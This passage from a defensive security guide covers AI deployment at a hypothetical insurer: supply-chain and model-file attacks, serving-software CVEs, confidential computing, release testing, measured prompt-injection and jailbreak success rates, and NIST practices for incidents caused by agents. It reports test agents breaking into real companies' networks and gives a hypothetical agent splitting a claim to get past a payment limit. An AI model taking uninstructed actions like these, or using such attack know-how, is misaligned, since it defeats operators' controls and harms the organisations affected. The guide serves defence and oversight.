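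| Layer | Rule for the claims model | Nearest SP 800-53 control | Status in NIST's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | No outside company's software on the same machine | SC-32, system partitioning | Candidate |
| Container | Only approved components; no administrator rights | CM-2, baseline configuration; SC-39, process isolation | Draft text for CM-2; SC-39 is a candidate |
| Serving software | Login switched on; scans every week and after each change | RA-5, vulnerability scanning | Draft text |
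| Model files | Signed, from a recorded source, encrypted on disk | SI-7, integrity; SR-4, provenance; SC-28, protection at rest | Candidates |
| Secrets | A separate account for each program; no keys in the container's settings | AC-6, least privilege | Draft text |
| Network | Calls only from the claims system; no route to the internet | SC-07(10), prevent exfiltration | Draft text |

A *baseline configuration* is the approved record of how a system is set up. In its draft text for CM-2, NIST asks organisations to consider adding machine learning libraries, pipeline settings and the models themselves to that record. The insurer needs to record settings as well as versions, because default settings can be unsafe. A standard vLLM installation has no login, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026). In The Hacker News' *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (2026), the security company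 Intruder reports finding the same default in many other AI projects.

### Harmful code in model files

A model's weights are only numbers, but some file formats can store instructions too. Python's *pickle* format, the basis of PyTorch's .pt and .pth files, saves an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. Those instructions can call other functions, so loading a tampered file can run an attacker's program. The *safetensors* format avoids this by storing only the numbers and a short description of their names, types and sizes. The insurer can require safetensors for every model and convert older files on an isolated machine that holds no company data.

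The online folder where a maker publishes a model may also contain Python programs. vLLM has a setting that is supposed to stop it from running them, but Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944* explains that version 0.14.1 ignored the setting for two families of models. The flaw remained because two earlier fixes were incomplete. LMDeploy, a similar program, ran such code without the user's permission in every version up to 0.12.3, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-46517* (2026) listed no patch when it appeared in June. The insurer shouldn't depend on the setting, and can remove all programs from a model's folder before copying the folder to the server.

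Even a format that stores only data needs a program that reads it safely. Ollama, for example, reads GGUF files. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) describes how an attacker could upload a file whose stated size was far larger than the data it held. Ollama didn't check the size, so it read past the end of the data into its own memory, which could contain keys and other users' conversations. It saved that memory as part of a new model, which the attacker could then make it send to a server of their choice.

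For the claims model, the insurer could handle files like this:

1. A developer downloads the open model from the maker's own account to an isolated machine and compares its hash with the one the maker published.
2. The developer converts the files to safetensors and deletes any programs.
3. A second person records the source, version, date and new hash, then signs the result with the insurer's key.
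4. The server checks the signature and hash every time it loads the model, and refuses to start if either is wrong.

The fine-tuned version goes through steps 3 and 4 again, with a link to the signed training data.

As with the training data, a signature proves who approved the files, not that they are free of poisoning or safe to load. If an attacker steals the signing key, the signature no longer proves who approved them either. The hash in step 1 doesn't help if an attacker controls the maker's account, because they can replace both the file and its hash.

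### Component inventories and the LiteLLM attack

The AI register lists whole systems, so the insurer also needs a *software bill of materials*, which lists every component of a program, including the components inside other components. For example, OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* traces a serious flaw in vLLM to FFmpeg, a video library inside the OpenCV image library, which vLLM uses. An inventory that listed only vLLM would not have matched a warning about FFmpeg. The insurer should record the version, source and hash of each component, and of the model files, the GPU driver and the container tools.

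The attack on LiteLLM, the gateway program whose malicious March releases stole credentials, shows how quickly a trusted component can become harmful. It began with Trivy, a program that scans software for known flaws. On 19 March 2026, attackers took over an automated account at Trivy and published a malicious release, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. They also changed 75 of the 76 version labels on the component that developers use to run Trivy automatically, so projects that specified an old version by its label received the new code.

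The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public site that distributes Python packages, says the compromised Trivy exposed a LiteLLM publishing token, which the attackers used to upload their versions directly. Users first reported the malware 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI withdrew it after 2 hours 32 minutes. By then it had been downloaded more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installations were fetching whatever version was newest.

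Suppose the insurer's build server had used LiteLLM and installed the newest version once a day, at a random time. It would have had about a one in ten chance (152 of 1,440 minutes) of installing the malware. PyPI recommends two measures that would have avoided this:

- A *lock file* records the exact version and hash of every package, so the installer rejects anything else. A plain list of version numbers isn't enough, because it doesn't include the hashes.
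- A *cooldown* makes the installer ignore releases younger than, for example, three days. The malicious LiteLLM releases lasted less than three hours. The same attackers' version of another package, telnyx, lasted 3 hours 42 minutes.

A cooldown works only if somebody else finds the malware before it ends. It would not protect against malware that stayed inactive for a month.

PyPI also lets projects publish through a system that issues short-lived tokens and records how each release was made. Once a project uses this system, a release without that record would look suspicious. LiteLLM adopted it only after the attack, so its users had no such warning in March. The insurer should apply these rules to its own security tools too, since scanning for flaws, as RA-5 requires, involves running a program like Trivy.

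### Flaws in serving software and GPU tools

Most flaws in AI software are familiar. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 security advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub and found mainly ordinary weaknesses, such as letting outsiders insert commands, and no type of coding weakness specific to language models. The team that patches the insurer's other servers can therefore handle these flaws too, as long as someone tells them which AI components are installed.

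Public flaws have an identifier beginning with "CVE" and usually a severity score from 0 to 10. The table gives five examples from 2025 and 2026.

| Flaw | Severity | What an attacker could do | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266 | 9.0 | Break out of a container and control the whole machine | 46 days from report to public advisory |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-22778 | 9.8 | Run commands on the server with a malicious video | Fix available on the day of publication |
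| Ollama, CVE-2026-7482 | 9.1 | Read the server's memory | Fixed months before the flaw had a public identifier |
| LMDeploy, CVE-2026-33626 | 7.5 | Make the server call internal addresses | Attacks began within 13 hours of publication |
| LMDeploy, CVE-2026-46517 | 7.8 | Run code from a model's folder | No fix at publication |

The vLLM flaw is the most relevant to the claims model. Operating systems put a program's data at unpredictable addresses in memory, which makes it hard for an attacker to overwrite the right spot. But vLLM's error message for a broken image included a memory address. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, says this reduced the number of guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about eight. The attacker could then send a video whose frames overflowed the space reserved for them and use the overflow to run commands.

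If the insurer's claims system forwarded customers' videos of storm damage to the server, a dishonest claimant could use a video to attack the server without having a login, because the claims system would send the video using its own login. The insurer could accept only a few file types and convert the files in a separate container with no network connection before they reach the model.

Companies that get vLLM as part of another product may also have to wait longer for fixes. NVD updated its record on 29 June, 147 days after the flaw became public, to add Red Hat's fixes for version 3.3 of its AI Inference Server.

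The Nvidia toolkit connects containers to GPUs, and many cloud services use it. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that a flaw in the toolkit could let a malicious container escape and gain full control of the machine beneath. The flaw was fixed in 46 days, according to the dates in Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025). That is quick for the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes flaws on to suppliers. *SoK* (2026), a review of language models in vulnerability research, reports that the median wait for a fix across 1,417 of the programme's advisories was between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016.

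Ollama's developers fixed the flaw fairly quickly, but the release notes didn't present the update as a security fix. @IT's *「CVE採番が数カ月放置された」Ollamaの脆弱性が危ない“3つの理由” 30万台に影響か* (2026) reports that a request for a CVE identifier then went unanswered for months. Without an identifier, scanning tools couldn't flag the flaw, so a company could have passed every scan while running the vulnerable version.

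### Patch deadlines for the claims model

Severity scores alone are a poor basis for patching deadlines. In *LMDeploy CVE-2026-33626 SSRF Exploited in the Wild Within 13 Hours of Disclosure*, spbavarva reports that attackers used the LMDeploy flaw, which scored 7.5, less than 13 hours after its disclosure. When Orca Security wrote about the vLLM flaw, which scored 9.8, nobody had publicly confirmed an attack. It also matters whether an outsider can reach the flaw and what they would gain from it.

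*SoK* examined flaws that appeared in a catalogue of known attacks within 90 days of publication. The median delay between publication and listing was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026, with the 2026 figures ending in mid-July. Most flaws never appear in such a catalogue, but if the insurer patched only once a month, it would take 15 days on average to install a fix, which is too slow for the flaws that attackers choose.

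| Situation | Temporary measure | Fix installed within |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers are using the flaw, and a claimant's file or a network request can trigger it | Switch off the affected feature, or the model, within 4 hours | 24 hours |
| No known attacks, but a claimant's file could let someone run code or read memory | Switch off the feature the same day | 2 days |
| Severity of 9.0 or more, but only someone already inside the server can use the flaw | Check the logs for signs of misuse | 7 days |
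| Any other flaw with a severity of 7.0 or more | None | 14 days |
| Everything else, including updates with no security label | None | Next monthly rebuild |

Under these rules, the insurer would have disabled video input on 2 February 2026 and installed vLLM 0.14.1 by 4 February. Version 0.14.1 still had the flaw that made vLLM ignore the setting about model programs, so the insurer would have needed to update it again later. The insurer would have had seven days to fix the Nvidia flaw, because an attacker would first need to run a container on its server. The monthly rebuild would have installed Ollama's unlabelled fix without a scanner having to detect the flaw.

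The middle column matters because a fix may not exist yet. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) found that developers had fixed 69% of flaws before disclosure and 28% afterwards, with a median delay of 25 days. The other 3% had no fix. The insurer can switch the claims model off for a while because handlers can value claims by hand.

The three-day cooldown slows patching. PyPI notes that two common update tools skip it by default for security fixes. The insurer can skip it too, but only for the package that has the flaw, and only after a developer compares the new release with the project's source code.

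### Isolation between tenants

If each of the department's 1,800 daily claims takes five seconds, the claims model uses the GPUs for two and a half hours a day, and they sit idle for the rest. Sharing the GPUs would use that idle time, but it becomes risky when the insurer doesn't control the other software on the machine.

Containers on one machine share an operating system, so the Nvidia flaw was particularly serious for cloud services that put several customers on the same hardware. A *virtual machine* has its own operating system and separates customers better, and a dedicated machine for each customer separates them better still.

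Attackers can also exploit GPU memory. Researchers at the University of Toronto used a technique called Rowhammer, repeatedly accessing parts of a GPU's memory until neighbouring bits flipped. Infosecurity Magazine's *GPU Rowhammer Attack Enables Privilege Escalation and Full System Compromise* reports that an ordinary program could use this technique to read and change other programs' data on the GPU, extract model weights and eventually control the whole computer. Nvidia recommends memory with error correction as a defence, but *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, 2026) describes an attack called GPUThor that worked on Nvidia workstation cards despite error correction.

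These are laboratory attacks, and the attacker has to run a program on the same GPU. The insurer could reasonably let its fraud team's forecasting program use the GPU's idle hours, since its own staff write and approve that program. It should not rent those hours to another company, and it should keep the developers' test copy of the model on a different machine because they often install new software alongside it.

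### Limiting outbound traffic

What a server can connect to is just as important as who can connect to it, though most policies concentrate on the second. The LMDeploy flaw let outsiders make the server send requests to internal systems, including the address where rented cloud machines collect their credentials. The LiteLLM malware sent stolen keys to an address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own, so a list of known bad addresses would probably not have included it.

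A list of permitted addresses works better. The claims server needs to reach only the claims system, the log and the internal store of approved software and model files. Connections to any other address fail and raise an alert. Updates arrive through the internal store, so the server never has to contact PyPI or a model-sharing site.

The insurer can also limit how much data leaves the server. If 1,800 replies a day average 5 kilobytes each, the server sends about 9 megabytes a day. A daily cap of 100 megabytes leaves plenty of room for busy days, and a thief copying 14 gigabytes of weights would need 140 days. The cap does little to protect a password or a medical summary, which fits easily within it. In its draft text for SC-07(10), NIST also suggests testing for exfiltration, at a frequency that depends on how sensitive the data are. The insurer could try to send an invented claim from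 the server to an outside address after every network change.

In 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' systems during tests after a misconfiguration had connected the test machines to the internet (Anthropic, September 2026, "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents"). These cases show that the network itself must enforce isolation, and that somebody must check that it does, whatever the model has been told about its surroundings.

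### Encryption while the model is running

Ordinary encryption protects data on disks and in transit, but a server normally decrypts the data before processing it. *Confidential computing* also keeps data encrypted in memory, with keys that the machine's owner doesn't have. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do this for virtual machines, and Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs extend the protection to model weights, prompts and replies. Through *attestation*, the hardware signs a record of the software it loaded, and a customer can check that record before sending any data.

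Confidential computing is mainly meant to protect a customer from whoever operates the machine. A cloud provider's administrator, or another customer who has broken into the host, should see only encrypted data. It doesn't help against flaws in the protected software. The vLLM flaw would have given an attacker the same access inside a protected virtual machine as outside it, and a user with a valid login can still ask the model for secrets.

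Estimates of the slowdown vary widely:

| Test | Hardware | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tuned software | Nvidia B200 | 1–3% |
| The same study, standard software | Nvidia B200 | 30–40% |
| Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference* | Nvidia H100 | 4–8% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | Nvidia H100 | 15–18% |

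Wang and colleagues report speed losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide by the slower speed, which gives the extra capacity needed to make up the difference. The actual drops are 15.0% and 17.5%. Wang and colleagues advise reserving 15–25% more capacity as a starting point. Their test machine's security settings were incomplete because Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts a computer, was switched off.

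Asad and Grunseid, who work for a company in this field, explain much of the variation. Every instruction sent to the GPU passes through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 millionths of a second. Their test program used 181 separate instructions to produce the next piece of text, and protection made that step take 2.4 times as long. When the software recorded all the instructions in advance and sent them as one batch, the step took only 4% longer. The claims model would be fast enough even with a 40% loss of throughput, since its two and a half hours of daily work would take just over four.

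The known attacks are a bigger concern. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes a circuit board that costs less than $200 to build. An attacker who already controls the server's software plugs the board in between the processor and the memory, where it discards some of the processor's updates. The processor checks that the data are properly encrypted but not that they are current, so it uses old values. On Intel's system, the researchers used this to read a protected machine's memory and to make an untrusted machine pass attestation.

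Intel and AMD had already said their protections did not cover physical attacks of this kind when researchers used a similar device in 2025. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company planned no mitigation. Customers who worry about the cloud provider's staff therefore still depend on locks and cameras in the provider's building.

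Other attacks need no physical access. "Fabricked", which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, let a malicious host read and change supposedly protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that AMD has listed firmware updates about eight months after the researchers notified it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software method for extracting the secret used to derive attestation keys on AMD's first processors with SEV-SNP.

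Attestation also has a gap that firmware can't fix. It shows which software a machine is running, but not that the customer is connected to that machine. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers tested seven ways of tying attestation to the customer's connection. In all seven, an attacker could still relay attestation from a genuine server while the customer's data went to another machine.

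The hypothetical insurer runs its claims model in its own building, so confidential computing would protect the data mainly from its own administrators. Patching and limiting outbound network traffic would improve security more for the same effort. If the insurer moved the model to rented machines, confidential computing would be worth adding as an extra barrier. The insurer should then choose current hardware, require the latest firmware in the attestation check, and keep the contract terms that forbid the provider from looking at its data.

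### Workload duties for bought models

When the insurer buys a model as a service, the supplier patches the serving software and checks the model files. The insurer keeps at least part of the other duties.

| Duty | Office assistant | Customer chatbot | Claims model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the application and its libraries | Supplier, but the insurer updates plug-ins and programs on staff computers | Insurer | Insurer |
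| Keep a component inventory | Product edition and connectors | Application, libraries and model version | Every layer |
| Limit outbound traffic | Choose which connectors may send data out | Allow only the supplier's endpoint, login, document store and log | No internet access |
| Protect secrets | Administrator accounts | Supplier's key and database passwords | All of them |

The chatbot's column is easy to underestimate, because a company that calls a supplier's model may still run several AI programs of its own. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* reports a flaw in the LiteLLM gateway, fixed in version 1.83.9, that could send a supplier's keys to an attacker's server. Check Point, the security company that found the flaw, warns that other platforms and internal tools include LiteLLM, so a company may be running it without having installed it. The insurer decided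 against a gateway, but it should still search the chatbot's component inventory for one.

The insurer can't inspect the supplier's servers, so it has to ask for evidence. It can ask how quickly the supplier patches critical flaws, whether customers share GPUs, and how the supplier checks model files before loading them. A supplier that uses the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix should also have a plan for correcting audit findings and report regularly on its progress, because control A&A-06 requires both. If the supplier allows itself 30 days to fix a critical flaw that the insurer would fix in two days, the insurer can negotiate a shorter deadline or keep confidential records off that system.

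## Testing, release, monitoring and incident response

The hypothetical insurer has to test how each system behaves before anyone relies on it, because a supplier that patches its servers on time can still sell a model that misstates an insurance policy. The insurer also has to keep monitoring each system after release, since models, guardrails and attacks all change.

### The release gate

A *release gate* is a set of tests that a new version must pass before it goes live. The insurer should write down the results that block a release before it runs the tests, because a team with a launch date will find reasons to accept almost any result. For the chatbot, the gate might look like this:

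| Subject | Test | What blocks release |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Call every endpoint without a login; scan every component | An endpoint not marked public answers; a flaw is past its patch deadline |
| Leakage | Invented customers ask 3,000 questions about their own and each other's claims | One customer's details appear in a reply to another |
| False answers | Claims staff mark 500 replies about cover | More than 5 wrong replies |
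| Harmful answers | 300 messages from invented customers in distress or danger | Any reply that fails to offer a person to talk to |
| Behaviour under attack | Two testers spend a week trying to make the chatbot break its rules | They reach a record or function that the customer has no right to |
| Wrongly blocked questions | 1,000 ordinary questions | The guardrail blocks more than 10 |

*Red-teaming* means testing a system by playing the attacker. It works best on a copy with the same login, retrieval and guardrails as the live system. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a customer chatbot that its developers red-teamed through a web interface much like the real one. They also counted how often it correctly passed vulnerable customers to a specialist, and tested its output filter on pairs of good and bad replies. NIST's draft taxonomy of attacks can serve as a checklist for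 testing agents.

Two determined testers will probably get the chatbot to write something embarrassing within a week, and it would never go live if that blocked release. Release therefore depends on what the testers can reach through the chatbot. The owner reviews embarrassing replies and decides whether to accept them.

The head of customer service, as the chatbot's owner, and the security lead sign off on the release. The data protection officer also signs if the release changes which data the chatbot uses. Developers present the results but don't sign, and any signatory can refuse. An accepted failure needs a written reason and an end date, like any other exception.

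The new version then goes to 5% of customers for a week. The old version stays installed so that one person can switch back within minutes. The insurer should rehearse switching back, because the old version may be unable to read stored data if the update changed its format. The agencies' joint guidance on agents, as quoted by TinyFish, recommends "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

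### How many tests are enough

If a system fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a failure, the insurer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate probably below | Failures this allows at 3,000 replies a day | At 50,000 chats a day |
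|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 30 | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.3 | 5 |

*AgentRedBench* (2026) tested its detector for attacks on agents on 110 harmless items. The detector raised no false alarms, but the reported 95% interval for the false-alarm rate reached up to 2.7%. At 50,000 chats a day, that upper limit would allow 1,350 false alarms daily.

Five wrong answers out of 500 is an error rate of 1%, but the true rate could be as high as 2.1%, or 63 wrong answers a day from the chatbot. Strict release tests also sometimes reject good systems. A chatbot that mishandles one distressed customer in 1,000 would fail the insurer's 300-message test about 26% of the time.

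Repeating a failed test until it passes makes a faulty version more likely to be approved. A version that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, but a 22% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts. The insurer should let developers rerun the test only after they have changed something, and should record every run.

Running 30,000 trials would cost about $1,560 at the prices used earlier for the chatbot's quota, or about 5 cents per reply. Having people mark every reply would cost more, since one minute each would take 500 hours. Software can instead search all 30,000 replies for a planted policy number, while people mark a much smaller sample for wrong advice. The results must also account for marking errors. If the software detects only 90% of leaks, a clean result over 3,000 trials shows a leak rate below about 0.11%, rather than 0.1%.

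The formula assumes that the trials resemble real use. Asking 30 questions ten times each doesn't give the same assurance as asking 300 different ones. It also assumes that nobody is choosing questions to cause a failure, as an attacker would.

### Measured results for guardrails and injection defences

Guardrails work reasonably well against known attacks. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) reports that, in most cases, existing filters let through less than 5% of successful jailbreaks.

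Defences do much worse under *adaptive* testing, in which testers change their attack in response to the defence. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, broke 12 published defences, most with attack success rates above 90%, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), attacks made with full knowledge of how the paper's own detector worked succeeded for 94% of harmful requests on one model and 98% on another, and the detector flagged none of them.

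Models have become harder to trick. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that collected about 272,000 injection attempts against 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% succeeded, depending on the model. The paper treats these rates as an upper bound for single attempts because participants could see the agent's whole conversation before attacking, which real attackers usually can't. But even at 0.5%, someone who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

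Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that by autumn 2026 human testers were close to running out of successful attacks on some newer models. The researchers used AI agents as attackers instead. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust of the seven models they tested, resisted every attempt in 87% of scenarios when the attackers had 150 tries, and in 66% when they had up to 320. The three open-weight models did so in 1%. A complete product might do better, because Google had switched off the defences it runs outside the model and the attackers' goals were harmless actions the user hadn't requested.

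Checks outside the model have held up better. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tried to extract secrets from a system prompt in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. Every defence that relied on a model eventually had a critical leak, the first after about 390 attacks and the last after about 2,770. A test that stopped at 250 attacks would have found only partial leaks. A fixed rule in the application that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt had no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

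Some of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells testing tools. Their scoring counted only word-for-word leaks, the same kind the filter blocked. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that attacks on an agent protected by Progent, which works outside the model, succeeded 4.2% of the time in ordinary tests and 2.6% in adaptive ones. The researchers warn that their adaptive attack may have been weak.

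Guardrails also block legitimate questions. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), researchers compared false alarms on harmless prompts:

| Guardrail | False alarms | Wrongly blocked at 3,000 prompts a day | At 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.1% | 3 | 50 |
| PromptGuard | 0.6% | 18 | 300 |
| GuardrailAgent | 1.6% | 48 | 800 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 2.2% | 66 | 1,100 |

A low rate doesn't by itself show that a guardrail works well, because one that never blocked anything would score zero. The insurer needs separate limits for wrongly blocked questions and missed violations, as *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) recommends. The guardrail in that study missed 31% of violations, and 27% of its blocks were mistakes, but the test set was small and the researchers wrote it themselves.

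The insurer's policy should therefore not rely on a guardrail, or on a model's own resistance to attack, as the only barrier to restricted data, payments or changes to records. Access lists, payment limits and fixed checks on replies must work even when the model does what an attacker wants. Guardrails still help stop careless or unskilled attempts and filter abusive text. If a supplier advertises that its product blocks 99% of attacks, the insurer should ask whether the testers could adapt their attacks, how many attempts they had, and whether the product was new to them.

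Guardrails also need updating. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes one that the security company Sangfor put into service at the end of March 2026. By June it had let through enough new kinds of threat for the researchers to select six and train an updated version for each. Each update is a release, so it needs to go through the gate.

### When the supplier changes the model

A supplier can change the model behind a chatbot even when the insurer has not changed the chatbot's code. The chatbot may then give longer or less accurate replies, or become easier to manipulate. The insurer should treat the change as a new release and repeat all the release checks.

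Unexpected model changes are easier to prevent than to detect. The chatbot can call a dated version of the model and log the version that the endpoint returns with each reply. An alert should go off if that version changes without an entry in the change record. These checks don't cover changes to the supplier's filters or serving software, and a supplier may not report every change to the model.

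The insurer can catch these by asking the same 200 questions every night. If the chatbot normally gets 95% right, it gives about 10 wrong answers a night, and an alarm set at 19 or more wrong answers would go off by chance about twice a year. If an update cut accuracy to 90%, the alarm would go off on about 63% of nights, and almost certainly within a week. The questions should include some that the chatbot ought to refuse, since an update can make a model more accurate but worse at refusing. Like the insurer's other test sets, the questions should stay out of training data.

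When the alarm goes off, the insurer can switch the chatbot back to the previous dated version if the supplier still offers it. It can't do this with the office assistant, because the supplier updates that product for everyone. For the assistant, the insurer can run a smaller set of questions every week, along with the planted labelled messages that test its filters, and turn off a feature while it investigates.

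### What to log

An AI incident may not be reproducible, so logs have to contain enough to reconstruct it, including the system's actual reply and the system versions that produced it. Participants in a NIST workshop pointed out that an AI system can respond differently under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

The same text is a risk to customers. Workshop participants saw a conflict between keeping prompts, outputs and tool records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them, as MeriTalk reports. The insurer's separate log for conversation text reduces the conflict, and each kind of record can have its own retention period and readers:

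| Record | Contents | Kept for | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | Customer reference, time, model version, tokens, accepted or refused | 13 months | Security analysts, administrators |
| Retrieval | Numbers of the documents fetched and refused | 13 months | Security analysts |
| Guardrail decisions | Rule, version, allowed or blocked | 13 months | Security analysts, chatbot team |
| Conversation text | Question and reply, before and after filtering | 30 days | Two service managers; security analysts with a recorded reason |
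| Changes | Who changed the system prompt, model, guardrail or document store, and who approved it | 3 years | Auditors, security analysts |
| Incident evidence | Copies of anything relevant | Until the case closes, with a review every six months | Incident lead, data protection officer, lawyers |

*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system with a similar separation. The system logs each decision, the policy version and the response time, and keeps raw prompts out of its routine measurements. The conversation log is classified as restricted and follows the insurer's 30-day rule for prompts.

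Keeping logs for 30 days may not be long enough. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga lists incidents from AI companies' tests in 2026. One went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after another, and Google took about four months to confirm a third. A company that kept logs for 90 days would have had 18 days left to save evidence of the first incident and six days for the second, and would have lost the evidence of the third.

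If a problem were discovered late, the insurer could still use its 13-month records to identify the customers and documents involved, but not to see what the chatbot wrote. That seems acceptable, because the insurer avoids storing a year of customers' medical worries. An agent's payments contain less private detail than chatbot conversations and can do more damage, so the insurer could keep the agent's tool calls in full for 13 months.

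An investigator must be able to suspend log deletion at once, whatever the retention period. A National Law Review article advises companies to reconcile evidence rules with privacy and retention rules before an incident. Logs should also be stored where neither the AI system nor its developers can edit them.

### Signs that a control is failing

The faulty Copilot filter described earlier gave customers no warning, which is typical of controls that fail by doing nothing. The insurer should therefore set alerts for an unexpected lack of activity from a control as well as for signs of trouble.

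| Signal | What may have failed |
|---|---|
| The guardrail blocks far fewer prompts than usual | An update switched it off, or attackers found a way round it |
| It blocks far more than usual | A new rule is too broad, or an attack is under way |
| A planted record appears in a reply | The permission check in retrieval |
| Replies get longer or the nightly score falls | The supplier changed the model |
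| The chatbot fetches documents it rarely uses | The search index, or a customer exploring its limits |
| An address that no application uses calls the endpoint | A credential is in the wrong hands |
| No log entries for ten minutes in working hours | The logging itself |

Alert thresholds need the same arithmetic as tests. If the guardrail blocks an average of 30 prompts a day and traffic stays steady, chance alone would produce a day with fewer than 15 blocks about once in three years. An alert for days below 15 would therefore raise very few false alarms, while an alert for days below 25 would raise more than one a week.

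Block rates don't show how often the guardrail is wrong. To measure the error rate, the insurer has to label a sample of decisions by hand, as *Persona Guardrail* points out. The paper also describes running a new rule in "shadow" mode, which records what the rule would have done without blocking anyone. People then examine the cases where the old and new rules disagree.

There is little official guidance on monitoring AI systems after release. In a March 2026 report on the subject, NIST (2026) recorded repeated calls for more guidance on methods.

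### Incidents in which the AI is the source

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents caused by an AI system itself rather than by an attacker. The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one or more agents taking significant *uninstructed* actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit the task or keep people in charge. A "near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

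An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If a claimant hides an order to pay in an invoice and the insurer's claims agent obeys, the payment falls outside the definition because the claimant directed it. The agencies wanted to distinguish between agents that depart from their task on their own and agents that somebody has hijacked. A hijacked agent needs better protection from hostile text, while one that strays on its own may need different training or a smaller role.

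Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed a broader division in slides for a NIST workshop. One class covers attacks on AI systems, including prompt injection, and the other covers harm from misuse or malfunction. Applied to the insurer, the two schemes give these results:

| Event | Raunak and Cihon's class | October definition |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays €200 because of hidden text in an invoice | Attack on AI | Outside it |
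| The agent, with no such text, tries to split a €600 claim into three payments, and the payment system refuses | Malfunction, if it causes harm | Probably a near-miss |
| The chatbot tells a customer that burst pipes aren't covered | Malfunction | Outside it, because no control failed |

On the first day, nobody may know which row applies. The insurer should therefore use a single response process and settle the label later.

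The ten practices, as the National Law Review and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarise them, are:

1. Build technical controls such as least privilege, single-use machines and short lists of permitted addresses, and expect agents to find any gaps.
2. Prepare people with drills, severity scores and outside auditors, and start only if senior leaders accept the risk.
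3. Monitor the model, the software around it, the machine and the network, and plant decoys to catch agents that leave their boundaries.
4. Test the monitors, keep agents away from them, and treat an agent's output as a possible attack on whatever reads it.
5. Preserve evidence, including actions that the system refused.
6. Shut down the activity, pause similar agents and revoke the credentials involved.
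7. Verify that containment works before restarting, for instance by replaying the incident against the new controls.
8. Inform and work with the organisations affected, even if they were only a stepping stone.
9. Make the government reports that the law requires, and share near-misses voluntarily.
10. Share information with the public where appropriate.

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate powerful agents, though they say the practices may also suit companies that deploy them. The Mitiga executive argues that this leaves out the businesses that such agents break into. He also notes that the monitoring list omits the accounts and access tokens that a deployed agent uses to act. He sells security services, but his point applies to the insurer, whose payment system keeps a log that the agent can't write to.

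NIST plans to cover AI incidents more fully in SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response. The current edition (NIST, 2025), finished in April 2025, fits incident response into the Cybersecurity Framework. According to MeriTalk, NIST plans a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and may add a Part B on misuse and malfunction. NIST may also update SP 800-92, its guide to logs, and has set no deadlines for any of this work. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) asks which example incidents would justify new guidance at all, since AI may be only the attacker's tool in some of them.

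### Legal reporting duties

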